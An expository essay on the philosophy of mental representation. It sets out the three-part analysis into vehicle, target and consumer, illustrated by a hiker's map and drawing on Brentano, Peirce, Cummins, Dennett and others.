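# Vehicle, Target and Consumer: The Three-Part Analysis of Representation

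## What it is for one thing to be about another

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. Maps, photographs, sentences and road signs are representations, and most cognitive scientists think that beliefs, perceptions and some patterns of brain activity are too. Philosophers disagree about what this relation consists in. One family of theories, which emerged in the philosophy of mind in the 1980s, divides it into three parts.

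Take a hiker who comes down off a hill with a paper map and wants to cross a small town to reach the railway station. She unfolds the map, finds the church on it, looks up at the actual church, and turns left. The sheet of paper with its ink does the representing, and philosophers call it the *vehicle*. The town is what she is using the sheet to stand for just now, and that makes it the *target*. The hiker herself is the *consumer*, a slightly unfortunate word for whatever uses a vehicle to settle what it does about a target. (Somebody also drew the map. The matching word for that role is *producer*.)

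Even this ordinary case seems to need a theory once we ask what connects the paper to the town. The paper would still have been about the town if she had studied it at home the night before, sixty miles away.

### Brentano's word

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the property of being about, or directed at, something. An intention to catch a train has intentionality because it is about a train, but intentions are not special in this respect, since beliefs, fears, memories and hopes have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows a person can aim at different targets. Medieval logicians used the related noun *intentio* for roughly what people now call a concept.

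Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality, or aboutness, into modern philosophy in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wanted a test that would separate mental phenomena from physical ones and so give psychology its own subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* counts six such tests in the book, and intentionality is the one that lasted. Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object". To judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something. He thought nothing physical shows anything like this. Most people now use "Brentano's thesis" to mean the claim that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality.

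Brentano's label for the feature, "intentional inexistence", has misled many readers. Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality* that the 1874 phrase means that the object exists *in* the mental act, and has nothing to do with things that fail to exist. Brentano raised the point about non-existence in a 1911 appendix. He observed that if one house is larger than another, the other house must exist too, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He therefore doubted whether thinking of a thing is a relation at all, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational". The problem as philosophers discuss it today owes more to that later remark, and to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who took it up in the 1950s, than to the famous 1874 passage.

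Some critics of the thesis deny that all mental phenomena are about something, and offer pains as a counterexample. Others deny that only mental phenomena are about something. The hiker's map is a difficult case for the thesis because it is about a town but is not a mental phenomenon.

### Being wrong, and being about what is not there

Suppose the map shows a footbridge behind the station, but a flood carried the bridge away last winter. The map is now wrong, but it is still a map of this town. If it weren't, the missing bridge would not make it wrong. Representation can be incorrect in a way that a relation such as one house being next to another cannot. *Misrepresentation* is the use of a vehicle whose target does not meet the condition that the vehicle specifies.

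Many philosophers hold that a state can represent only if it could also misrepresent. There are marginal exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions a representation whose content is "something or nothing", which could hardly be false. Other representations are meant to change the world, and "false" is the wrong word for their failures. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a shopping list. If a customer uses the list but buys the wrong things, the mistake is the customer's. If a detective following the customer writes an identical list as a record, and it doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. In both cases, though, the list sets a condition that the contents of the basket may or may not meet.

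Error also helps explain behavior, which is much of the reason anyone outside philosophy should care about it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a man who misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. His mistake explains why he misses the train, and also details such as how late he is. If he has the time wrong by fifteen minutes, he arrives on the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train has gone.

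The second peculiarity, which Brentano noticed in 1911, is that a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. If the sun shines on a garden, both the sun and the garden exist. But Billy can love Santa and spend his weekends searching for unicorns, though neither Santa nor unicorns exist. Chisholm argued from this that aboutness cannot be a physical relation between a mental state and its object, since a physical relation requires both of its terms to exist. The same problem arises for a developer's street plan of a suburb that nobody ever built. What the plan's target is, if it has one, is a question for the account of targets.

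The two peculiarities are connected. Suppose a simple device normally enters a certain state when something red is in front of it, and that this state has the content *there is red here*. If the device enters that state when nothing red is around, the state is, in a very small way, about an instance of red that does not exist. This doesn't explain how a thought can be about unicorns, but it suggests that explaining error would be a start on explaining how representations can be about things that don't exist.

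### Smoke and tree rings

An obvious first theory is that one thing is about another when the two are reliably correlated, as smoke is with fire and the number of rings in a tree stump is with the tree's age. People naturally say that smoke "means" fire. The philosopher Paul Grice called this *natural meaning* and distinguished it from the way the word "fire" means fire. Anyone can say the word when there is no fire, perhaps to mislead somebody.

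Smoke and tree rings cannot be wrong. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that a tree that has survived severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years. If a tree lived eighty years and has seventy-four rings, a forester who counts them and writes down "74 years" has made a mistake. The rings are exactly what eighty years of that weather produced, and the error arises only because the forester takes them as a guide to the tree's age. Nothing in the tree does this, and many philosophers conclude that a representation needs a user as well as an object.

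Fred Dretske, who built a theory of mind on relations of this kind, defined them precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) reports that, on his definition, an event R *indicates* a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. Nothing can therefore indicate a condition that does not obtain. If there is no fire, the smoke did not indicate fire on that occasion. Misrepresentation is common, so representation and indication must be different relations.

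Loosening the definition doesn't help. *Correlational information* is a statistical link between a vehicle and a condition, and it requires only that one raise the probability of the other. Suppose the probability of fire in a valley is 0.01 overall, but 0.9 on days when smoke hangs over the ridge. On one smoky day, there is no fire, and the smoke comes from a machine at the village theatre. Someone who runs for a bucket is wrong about the fire, but the correlation is unchanged, because it holds across the whole run of days and allows for some smoky days without fire.

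A further difficulty is that any one vehicle correlates with many conditions at once. Shea warns against simply picking the strongest correlation. A bird overhead may be an eagle, but it is more likely to be an eagle or a crow. Adding alternatives can never lower the probability, so a rule of choosing the most probable condition would keep widening the content until nothing could make it false. Shea and many others still expect correlation to be one ingredient in a good theory, but the theory also needs something that allows a representation to be wrong.

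### The paper, the town and the street plan

The word *content* has come in several times already, and it needs pinning down, because in ordinary talk it slides easily into "target". The content of a vehicle is the condition the vehicle specifies, which its target may or may not meet. On the hiker's map the three come apart like this:

| | On the hiker's map | How to pick it out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The sheet, with its lines and colours | By its physical pattern, without mentioning any town |
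| Target | This town, which she is walking through | By what she is using the sheet for on this occasion |
| Content | Streets laid out thus, a church here, a footbridge there | By what a town would have to be like for the map to be right |

The vehicle, target and content can each vary while the others stay the same. If a walker photographs her paper map of a town and uses the photo instead, she has a new vehicle with the same target and, unless the photo is blurred, the same content. If she buys a newer edition that leaves out the footbridge, the content changes but the target is still the town.

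In the most instructive variation, she has pulled the wrong sheet out of her rucksack, an accurate map of the next town. But she is using it to find her way through this town, which does not meet the condition, so she will probably miss her train.

That way of locating error comes from Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*. On his account, a use of a representation is an error when the target of that use fails to satisfy the representation's content. Because "error lives in the gap between target and content", as he puts it, whatever fixes the target must be independent of whatever fixes the content, a requirement that later theories have had to address. Otherwise error would be impossible. If the content of the map determined what she was using it for, using the sheet would automatically aim it at the next town. If the target determined the content, any sheet she used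 here would become a correct map of this place.

The same structure shows up in perception. Someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is presumably some event in the person's brain, the target is the newspaper, and the content is *cat*.

The vocabulary varies in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the source of the newspaper example, describes representation as a three-place relation between vehicle, target and content, whereas the three-part analysis puts the consumer in third place. The two lists are compatible because content is the condition that determines whether the hiker's use of the paper is correct or mistaken, not an additional object like the hiker herself. What fixes that condition is one of the main things in dispute. Writers also differ over what "content" means. Martínez uses it for whatever a representation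 represents, which is common and harmless until a representation is mistaken. It is then unclear whether the content of the perception was the cat or the newspaper.

### Borrowed aboutness

The map is a problem for Brentano's thesis because it is about a town but is not mental. The usual defence is that the map is about the town only because a cartographer meant it that way and the people who buy it take it that way. The same goes for words. On the most obvious account, "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. Philosophers say that such things have *derived intentionality*, aboutness that one thing has because something else already has it. Aboutness that does not depend on the aboutness of something else is *original intentionality*.

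Some representations must be about things without getting their aboutness from other representations. If a word gets its aboutness from a thought, and that thought gets its own from a further thought, the explanation never ends. It does not help to say that a person's concept of a dog is about dogs because it calls up images of dogs and the sound of barking. As Shea replies, one can then ask what makes those images be of dogs.

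Daniel Dennett rejected any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, on the ground that so-called original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. Shea allows that beliefs and desires might borrow their content from public sentences, rather than the other way round. Neither view makes the regress harmless. Dennett's comes closest to changing the question, because on his view the explanation has to start with natural selection in any case.

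The distinction shows a limit of the hiker example. Her map is a good case for telling vehicle, target and consumer apart, since all three are easy to see, but a poor one for explaining how aboutness begins, because the map's aboutness depends on thoughts she already has about churches and stations.

### Defining it without presupposing it

If some aboutness is original, an account of representation must explain it in terms that do not presuppose meaning or thought. This requirement is the *naturalism constraint*. Cummins says that in practice it rules out semantic words such as "means", "refers" and "true", as well as words for states of mind such as "believes", "desires" and "intends".

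Many philosophers accept the constraint because they want representation to fit into the physical world. Cummins gives this reason little weight. He cannot do without numbers, sets and propositions, and has no idea how to give a physicalist account of them, so he feels he can't insist on one for representation. His own reason for accepting the constraint is explanatory, because "representation" is a general semantic term and a definition of it that used "refers" or "means" would be circular.

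The reason for the ban on "believes" and "intends" is that cognitive science explains how creatures think, perceive and plan by saying that they process representations. If being a representation meant being understood by a thinker, the science would be explaining thinking by appeal to thinking. Cummins warns against a circle in which belief is explained by rationality, rationality by representation, and representation by belief.

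The constraint limits which functions a theory can appeal to, as well as which words it can use. Many theories in this field appeal to functions, that is, to what a thing is *for*. A computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers intended it to be, so explaining its function already requires the designers' thoughts. The heart is for pumping blood, although nobody had to intend that. Theories of original intentionality can appeal only to functions like the heart's.

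By the same standard, the definitions of target and consumer given for the hiker are provisional. They describe her as *using* the paper to *stand for* the town, and both phrases depend on her understanding of what she is doing. To satisfy Cummins, an account would have to explain what using is in a system that understands nothing, such as a small part of a brain.

It is an open question whether anyone can explain aboutness in other terms. W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that no one can, and thought we must therefore give up either physicalism or any serious science of intention. Donald Davidson, Hilary Putnam and John McDowell doubted the project for their own reasons. Shea answers that no one has given a compelling argument in advance that it must fail, so we should try it and look at the results. That seems fair, provided that failed attempts count as evidence against the project.

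Cummins separates the question of definition, "What is it for one thing to represent another?", from questions that experiment can largely settle, such as which things a mind represents and how a brain stores them. The analysis into vehicle, target and consumer is an attempt to answer the question of definition without mentioning meaning or thought, a constraint that makes the question harder. An answer must specify what has to be true of a physical item, a state of affairs, and a system that uses the item in dealing with that state of affairs, for the item to be about the state of affairs and to be capable of misrepresenting it.

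## Why representation is said to need a user as well as an object

Most philosophical writing on representation leaves out the user. It treats representation as a two-place relation between a thing that represents and a thing that is represented, and looks for the conditions under which that relation holds. On this view, the hiker's map is about the town because something connects the two, perhaps the survey the map was drawn from or the match between its lines and the streets, and it would be about the town even if nobody ever used it.

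The two-place view fits the way people talk. "This is a map of the town" mentions a map and a town but no user. But the view has the same problem that smoke and tree rings raised for correlation. Many things correlate with or look like other things, and almost none of them are representations. A two-place theory has to find a connection between the two things that only representations have. Its critics suspect that no such connection exists, because representations differ from the rest in having a user.

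Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, takes an example from Ruth Millikan in which engineers build an instrument to detect radiation leaks. No leak ever happens, so every alarm the instrument gives is false, yet the alarms still represent leaks. The engineers' intentions might supply the missing connection between alarms and leaks, but a two-place view that appeals to those intentions brings in people who have a use for the alarm.

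### Peirce's three terms

The three-place view goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called its terms *sign*, *object* and *interpretant*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* gives the example of a molehill on a lawn, where the molehill is the sign, the mole is the object, and the interpretant is, roughly, the lawn owner's understanding that there is a mole. The molehill signifies a mole because moles make such heaps. Its colour and size hardly matter, since they vary with the soil and the mole. The encyclopedia calls the element of a sign that does the signifying the "sign-vehicle", a term closely related to "vehicle".

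Peirce insisted that this relation is not just a set of two-place relations. Giving is similar. When Larry gives Fido food, more happens than Larry letting go of the food and Fido getting it, because both would also happen if Larry dropped his lunch and Fido found it. Likewise, a mole could cause a molehill, and the molehill could make the lawn's owner think the lawn looks a mess, without being a sign of a mole to him. For it to be one, his thought has to be about the mole, and because of the way the molehill is connected with the mole.

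The interpretant is an effect, though readers often take it to be a person. In a letter of 1908 Peirce did define it as an effect "upon a person", but he called these words "a sop to Cerberus", added because he despaired of making his own broader idea understood. A definition from about 1902, collected by Marty (1997), illustrates that broader idea. If a sunflower, by turning towards the sun, became able to reproduce another sunflower that turned in just the same way and had the same power, it would represent the sun without involving a mind. Peirce thought this possible, but suspected that thought might be the only kind of representation that actually exists.

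Barbara von Eckardt brought Peirce's analysis into the philosophy of cognitive science in 1993. Her three terms are a representing vehicle, a represented object and an interpretation, and she added that not every effect on a person is an interpretation. If the hiker's map is dusty and makes her sneeze, it has affected her but she has not interpreted it. To count as an interpretation, the effect has to put the hiker into an appropriate relation to the town. For something public like a map, the obvious candidate for that relation is thinking about the town.

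Bechtel (1998) distinguishes what is represented, the representation, and its user. The user is the thing the representation affects, rather than the effect, and it need not be a person. One of Bechtel's users is the valve of a steam engine.

The terms *interpretant*, *interpreter* and *consumer* have different meanings. When the hiker reads her map, the interpretant is her coming to believe that the station lies to the left of the church, and the interpreter is the hiker. She is also the consumer of the paper map, but the consumer of a pattern in her brain that stores the route is whatever mechanism in her brain turns a stored route into steps. That mechanism is not a person and understands nothing. A theory that has to explain understanding cannot begin with an interpreter, because an interpreter is a consumer that already understands.

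### The schema

In terms of a vehicle V, a target T and a consumer C, the three-place view comes to this: V is about T for C when C uses V to settle what it does with respect to T. In separate steps:

1. V is a physical item or pattern that can take different forms, and an observer could tell these apart without mentioning T.
2. C can do more than one thing with respect to T.
3. Which of these things C does depends, at least in part, on the form that V takes.
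4. C depends on V in this way because V serves as its guide to T, and not merely because V happens to affect it.
5. Therefore V is about T for C.

The lines on the hiker's sheet could have been different. Whether she turns left or right at the church depends on the lines, which she follows because she takes them as a guide to the streets.

Bechtel quotes a similar, earlier definition by Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. For Newell, X designates Y relative to a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. The definition has the merit of not mentioning minds, but it fails when the hiker pulls out the wrong sheet. Her turns then depend on the street layout of the next town, which the surveyor mapped, so by Newell's definition the sheet designates the next town and she is not mistaken about this one. The schema gives the better answer,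 that she is using the sheet on this town. It doesn't settle what the sheet specifies about the town, which is the sheet's content and needs a separate account.

Several words in the schema also need explaining. "Uses" has to mean more than "is affected by", or every cause would be a representation to its effects. "Serves as its guide", which plays the same role in the fourth step, is no clearer. "Settle" cannot mean "settle alone", since the hiker also relies on her eyes and memory. The phrase "with respect to T" is the most troublesome, because doing something with respect to the station sounds very much like doing something *about* the station.

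### If every interpretation is another sign

Peirce held in the 1860s that an interpretant is another sign of the same object. For example, when the owner of a lawn sees a molehill and thinks of a mole, his thought is also about a mole, so it is a sign and needs its own interpretant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the chain of signs cannot stop. Suppose there were a last sign. It would produce no interpretant, but a sign must produce one, so it would not be a sign after all. Since interpretants are signs, it could not be the interpretant of the item before it. That earlier item would then have no interpretant, so it would not be a sign either, and the same reasoning would apply to every item back to the molehill.

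Peirce knew the chain was endless, and this suited him because he was arguing against Descartes and wanted to deny that any cognition is the first cognition of its object. Scholars disagree about how long he kept the doctrine. Short confines it to the early work, while Liszka and Savan find it throughout.

The endlessness of the series may be a less serious problem than its circularity. By about 1902 Peirce was calling the series "virtual", which might mean only that someone who understands a sign could always go on to explain it further. Peirce noticed the circularity himself. In 1905 he wrote that a sign is something that determines, or might determine, another sign of the same object. He added that this is true but would be a vicious circle if taken as a definition, since it does not explain what makes the interpretant a sign of that object. A longer series does not solve the problem,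 because each sign in it still depends on the next one to be about the object.

Allowing interpretants that are not signs stops the regress. Peirce accepted in 1904 that such interpretants exist. In 1909 he described the final interpretant, the one that inquiry into a sign would end with, in terms of how the sign would lead any mind to act.

The philosopher Gerard O'Brien has worked out a similar answer for mental representation. A map causes thoughts about the town, and those thoughts change how the hiker is disposed to behave towards the town. Now take the vehicle in her brain. It need not cause yet another thought in order to count as interpreted. It only has to change her dispositions to behave towards the town, as the thoughts did in the case of the map. A disposition is not a sign and needs no interpretant, so the chain stops. (O'Brien sees a cost here: if dispositions fix what a vehicle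 is about, its being about that can hardly help to cause them.)

O'Brien says that one can "presumably" describe these dispositions without mentioning any further mental representation, and the theory depends heavily on that assumption. One can say that certain muscles contract when light of a certain pattern falls on her retina, but that description doesn't mention the town. The theory needs a disposition to behave *towards the town*, and it has to explain what makes the disposition one towards the town.

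Being physically directed towards something is not enough to be about it. Oreffo (2019) points out in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality* that many plants grow towards the sun, and that dropped objects fall towards the earth's centre of mass, without being about either. Physical direction also picks out the wrong object when someone makes a mistake. If the wrong sheet leads the hiker to the door of a bakery, her behaviour is physically directed towards the bakery, although she is trying to reach the station. The theory can't appeal to what she is trying to reach, because an attempt is already about something.

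The phrase "behaviour towards T" reintroduces aboutness unless someone can explain what makes behaviour concern one thing rather than another without mentioning aims or thoughts. The history of the behaviour might explain this. Perhaps a frog's snap is directed at flies because its ancestors fed themselves by snapping at flies. Whether that explanation works depends on the account of the consumer. Even without it, O'Brien's proposal helps by replacing an endless series of representations with one phrase about behaviour, which may well be easier to analyse.

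### A book on a shelf

Suppose a history of the Crimean War sits unread in a library. On a strict reading of the schema, the book is about the war only while someone is using it, so it starts being about the war when a reader opens it and stops when she puts it back.

Peirce wavered over such cases. In 1873 he wrote that a thing with a real connection to its object, like a weathercock that turns with the wind, is fit to become a sign but is not one unless somebody uses it as one. In 1902 he wrote that the interpretant need not exist yet: "A being in futuro will suffice." The usual reply to the closed book follows his 1902 view. The book keeps its capacity to make readers think about the war, just as sugar is soluble before it is dissolved, and people report that capacity when they say what the book is about.

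Such capacities are too easy to come by. Someone could invent a code in which the pebbles on a certain beach spell out a history of the Crimean War, so the pebbles too have the capacity to make somebody think about it. The reply therefore has to specify whose thoughts count. The natural choice is people who already have what it takes to read the book. Past readers should count too, since otherwise a clay tablet would have stopped being about a delivery of grain when the last person who knew the script died. With this amendment, the schema says that V is about T for C when C uses V, *or is equipped to use it*, to settle what it does with respect to T. The words "for C" matter because the same book is about the war for people who read English and about nothing for the silverfish in its binding.

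A book is an easy case in one respect, because its aboutness is derived. It can be about a war because the historian's thoughts were about that war, even if no one reads it.

A memory is a harder case. Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *Something old, Something new*, describe it as a standard assumption of cognitive science that some representations outlast the states of the world that gave rise to them. While the hiker sleeps on the train home, she still has the street plan in her memory, but nothing is consulting it, and it has no author who could make it about anything. The amended schema still covers it, since the plan would guide her if she came back.

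### A conscious thought that nobody acts on

Some philosophers think an account of representation should start from conscious experience rather than use. Suppose that the hiker, back home in bed, pictures the church without planning anything. Her thought already seems to be about the church, whatever she does next, and she seems to know this without waiting to see where the thought leads. On the theory of *phenomenal intentionality*, original intentionality is phenomenal consciousness, the experienced side of mental life.

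In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici present a dialogue about thoughts of things that don't exist. The thought that Santa Claus is jolly differs from the thought that Pegasus is jolly. Neither Santa nor Pegasus exists, so the difference can't be a relation to an existing object. This is a problem for the two-place view, and also for the three-place schema, since it too has a place for an object. One position in the dialogue avoids the problem by denying that aboutness is a relation. On this position, a thought's content is an aspect of the thought itself, somewhat as breadth is an aspect of a broad smile.

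Oreffo also considers someone looking straight at a circular disc. It seems impossible for the experience to keep feeling exactly the same and yet begin to represent the disc as square. But if a state's use determined its content, one might expect this to be possible, because some mechanism in the brain could start using the same state to deal with squares.

A defender of the schema could agree that feel and content go together and suggest that the feel depends on use too. The hiker's thought in bed calls up the street beside the church and leaves a trace in her memory, so processes inside her head use it. Bourget and Mendelovici themselves treat it as obvious that what people represent affects their later mental states and behaviour. The disagreement is over whether these effects help make the hiker's thought a thought about the church or merely follow from its being one.

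A thought with no effects at all would help settle whether representation needs a user, and Peirce described one in 1902. In his example, an idea arises in a consciousness that is annihilated before the idea produces any outward sign or lasting effect. He said that nobody could ever discover that the idea had occurred, and that he found it difficult to see what it would mean to say that it had. This will persuade only people who already tie meaning to what someone could find out. A believer in phenomenal intentionality can reply that the thinker knew of the idea while it lasted.

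The theory does less well with states that are not conscious, such as the sleeping hiker's street plan and most of the brain states that cognitive scientists call representations. If original intentionality is consciousness, these states must either derive their aboutness from conscious ones or have none. Oreffo, who also thinks that all original aboutness is mental, rejects the restriction to conscious states. The theory also requires anyone who wants to explain aboutness in physical terms to explain consciousness in those terms, which is no easier. These are good reasons for cognitive scientists to prefer the schema, but they don't refute the phenomenal view of the hiker's thought about the church.

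### Aboutness without a vehicle

Daniel Dennett agrees that physical items carry information only when they have roles in larger systems, but his account of belief starts from the whole system. An observer who takes what he calls the *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On this *interpretationist* view, to have beliefs about something is to be a system whose behaviour this method predicts well. The method is usually the only practical way to predict what people will do, though for a thermostat it adds nothing to knowing what the device is for.

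The hiker wants to catch a train and believes that the station is to the left of the church, so we predict that she will turn left. The prediction succeeds whether the route is on paper, in her memory, or spread across her habits in a way that leaves no identifiable vehicle. The chief attraction of the view is that we can say what she believes without first finding the vehicle.

One might object that treating a system as rational is itself thinking, so the observer needs an observer too. The interpretationist can answer that the predictions only have to be ones that would succeed if someone made them. Stephen Stich raised a more damaging objection. People often have irrational or bizarre beliefs, and a method that assigns the beliefs a rational agent ought to have cannot identify them. Suppose the hiker is working from memory and has confused two towns. An observer who knew only her situation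 and purposes would have no reason to expect the particular wrong turn she takes. To predict it, the observer would have to know something about the vehicle, the state inside her that she is relying on.

### Four parts instead of three

Some authors who accept a user also add a producer. Martínez does so, and for the hiker's map the producer is the cartographer. Including the producer helps to locate faults. If laboratory staff stay at their desks during a radiation leak, either the instrument failed to sound or they ignored it. Theorists also disagree about whether the producer or the consumer fixes the content. Millikan and David Papineau say the consumer does, while Dretske and Karen Neander say the producer does. Still, a producer seems easier to do without than a consumer. If a damp stain on a wall happened to match the streets of a town, the hiker could use it to find her way, although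 nothing had made it for that purpose.

Markman and Dietrich also list four conditions, but the extra one is a rule of correspondence. They require a representing world, a represented world, processes that use the information, and a consistent set of relations that determine how elements of the representing world stand for elements of the represented world. Their example is Amos Tversky's model of similarity, which treats an object as a set of features. If one object has the features *blue*, *round* and *large*, and another has *blue*, *round* and *small*, a process compares the two sets and counts *blue* and *round* as shared and the sizes as the difference. The process has no contact with the objects, so if *blue* stood for blue in one set and for heavy in the other, the comparison would run the same way but its result would be worthless. Tversky deliberately left open how the sets of features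 arise, so his model has a user and a rule but no account of a producer.

The rule helps to answer the question that the schema left open, which is what a vehicle specifies about its target. The consumer does not look up this rule in the way that a hiker looks at the key printed in the corner of her map. If a mechanism in her brain had to look up a key, that key would be another representation, with a key of its own, and the regress would return. For this reason von Eckardt and others doubt that convention could connect mental vehicles to their objects. The rule has to lie in the way the consumer works, so that a scientist could write it down although the consumer never reads it. Bechtel makes the related demand that a state counts as a representation only if its format suits the process that uses it.

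## The vehicle: the thing that does the representing

The vehicle can be the hiker's map or the pattern in her brain that stores the route. The map is easy to identify, but a neuroscientist looking for the brain pattern needs criteria for recognising it. Under the schema, a vehicle must be physical, identifiable without mentioning what it represents, able to vary, and able to affect what happens next through that variation.

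### Things that fall short of being vehicles

A sentence, a map and perhaps a brain state are all vehicles that can express the proposition that the station lies to the left of the church. The proposition itself is not a vehicle, because it has no location or mass and can't move a muscle or close a switch.

A harder case is a belief that someone holds only in the sense that she would agree if asked. The hiker has presumably never wondered whether the church is smaller than the moon, but she would say at once that it is, and there may be nothing in her head that stands for this particular fact. O'Brien, in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, quotes a 1982 passage in which Dennett makes fun of the idea that information must "weigh something" before it can have an effect. Dennett suspects that this is almost backwards, because he thinks the role in a larger system comes first. But something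 still has to fill that role, and to answer correctly, the hiker presumably draws on what she has stored about churches and about the moon, which does need vehicles.

A vehicle need not be a lasting object. A spoken word, for example, is over in half a second. Koch observes in *Does Resemblance Really Matter?* that causes are events, whereas talk of vehicles sounds like talk of objects. Koch suggests that we might think of mental vehicles as slices of a chain of events in the brain. But the fact that a vehicle of thought is physical does not imply that it is in the brain. *Extended mathematical cognition* defines *vehicle internalism* as the further claim that all the vehicles of our mental representations are inside the skull. Someone who thinks that figures on paper can be part of a person's arithmetic will deny that claim, but can still agree that every vehicle is physical.

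The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. *Situated Neural Representations* uses it to show that one physical symbol can have different contents, and that people can recognise a symbol without knowing any of them. A child who speaks neither language could circle every "burro" on a shopping list. The printed word "station", a little picture of a train and a loudspeaker announcement can all mean *station*, but they have nothing else in common, so "whatever means *station*" does not pick out a vehicle. "Her memory of the church" has the same defect when used to describe something in the hiker's brain. The neuroscientist could learn from it what the vehicle is supposed to be about, but she could not use it to recognise the vehicle.

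A weathercock on a pivot can be a vehicle for the direction of the wind, but an iron cockerel cemented to the roof facing west cannot, even when the wind is from the west. A weathercock that has rusted solid is less clear, because it was made to turn, so one might say that it now misrepresents the wind. A printed map doesn't turn with anything, but it varies in the relevant sense because the printer could have printed different lines.

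A vehicle must vary in a way that affects its consumer. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien discusses Dretske's example of a thermostat that contains a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, the strip bends until it touches a contact and closes a circuit, which lights the furnace. O'Brien then imagines a strip whose temperature changes in perfect step with the room's but whose shape stays the same. Because the switch depends on the strip's shape, the furnace never responds.

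Sunburn varies with time spent in the sun, but Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *In Defense of Representation*, exclude it because a system has to use the information in pursuing its goals. They exclude the eardrum for the same reason, and this case shows that the four conditions don't settle what counts as a vehicle. An eardrum is physical and easy to recognise, it moves with the sound, and its movements strongly affect what happens further into the auditory system. If it is not a vehicle, that must be because nothing uses those movements in the right way, which is a fact about consumers.

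### Types and tokens

If a shop stocks a thousand copies of the map, there is one map in one sense and a thousand in another. Philosophers call the pattern the copies share a *type* and each copy a *token*. Only tokens have effects. The hiker used her own sheet to cross town, and the copies still in the shop played no part. But when people recognise a vehicle "again", they are often looking at a new token of a familiar type.

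The type "burro" has two contents, and a single content can also have vehicles of many types. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* points out that ink on paper, sound waves, chalk on a blackboard and firing neurons can all carry the content *red*. The article adds that a scientist who has only neural data can't predict what a person is representing unless each content is linked to its vehicles in some fixed way, and that there is no such strong link.

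Even tokens of the same type in the same language can differ in content. The "You are here" stickers on a town's street maps all look the same, but the one outside the church marks a different place from the one outside the bakery.

### Red without redness

A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. The word "red" on this page is black, and a sentence about a long war can be short. Nobody confuses the two sets of properties in the case of words, but the confusion comes more easily with brains, perhaps because a person who pictures a tomato seems to have something red and round before the mind. Cummins once objected that theories on which mental representations resemble their objects would put redness and sphericity in the brain. The objection works against a theory that requires a brain state to be red in order to represent red, but a theory need not require this.

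A vehicle sometimes has the property it represents. A paint sample card, for example, represents a shade of red by being that shade. But we can't infer that a vehicle is red just because it represents something red.

It is much harder to resist the same inference about time, from the order in which a person sees things happen to the order of the brain events that represent them. In a 1992 article, the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argued that the two orders can differ. One of their examples is an experiment by Kolers and von Grünau, published in 1976. When two small spots light up in quick succession a little way apart, people see a single spot that moves. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had asked Kolers what would happen if the spots were different colours. When they are, the spot seems to set off in its first colour and change abruptly to the second halfway across.

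The viewer seems to see the colour change in mid-journey, before the second spot appears. But the brain could not have represented a change to, say, green until it had registered the second spot's colour, so the vehicle for the change must come after that. Similarly, "She caught her train after crossing the town" mentions the train first, but readers understand that she crossed the town first.

Dennett and Kinsbourne go further and deny that the order of brain events ever fixes the order a person experiences. One signal can reach one part of the brain before another signal does and reach a second part after it, so anyone who disagrees has to say which place of arrival counts. Dennett and Kinsbourne find no place where all the signals come together. This is a claim about how brains are built, and it could be false without affecting the simpler point about vehicle and content. It also matters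 only at small scales, since the temporal smearing they describe lasts at most several hundred milliseconds.

People can make the same mistake about structure. Anyone who can think that the church is taller than the station can also think that the station is taller than the church, as if the thought had parts that she could rearrange. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, sorts theories of the mind by whether they hold that the vehicles in her brain have matching parts. Those who believe in a "language of thought" say they do. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple connected units, allow that vehicles without such parts might explain the same abilities. Either view could be right, but inferring the structure of a brain state from the structure of a thought requires an argument or some evidence.

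### Sentences, maps and mercury

Vehicles differ a good deal in form, and the easiest way to see how is to change what each one represents and see what has to change in the vehicle physically.

| Vehicle | What changes when the content changes | What can change without affecting the content |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence "The church is 200 metres from the station" | A word, a numeral or the word order | Typeface, size and colour of ink |
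| A map of the town | The shape of a mark, or its position among the other marks | The shade of the paper |
| A column of mercury in a thermometer | The height of the column | The colour of the case |

Changing one digit in the sentence can turn 200 metres into 201 or into 900, so the size of the physical change is unrelated to the size of the change in content. To move the church from 200 metres to 900 metres away on a map, the cartographer has to draw it four and a half times as far from the station, which usually changes its distance from the bakery and the river too. She also has to show which side of the station the church is on, which the sentence leaves open.

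The mercury column has no separate parts for separate facts. Its height is a single quantity, and any change in it, however slight, can be a change in the temperature it represents. The heights also come already in order. If one column is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third, just as with temperatures. Nothing in the shapes of the numerals 8 and 9 puts one before the other, so whoever uses numerals has to supply the order. The strip in the thermostat is like the mercury in this respect, since its degrees of curvature also have an order of their own. (Whether such a match of order is what gives a vehicle its content is a separate question.)

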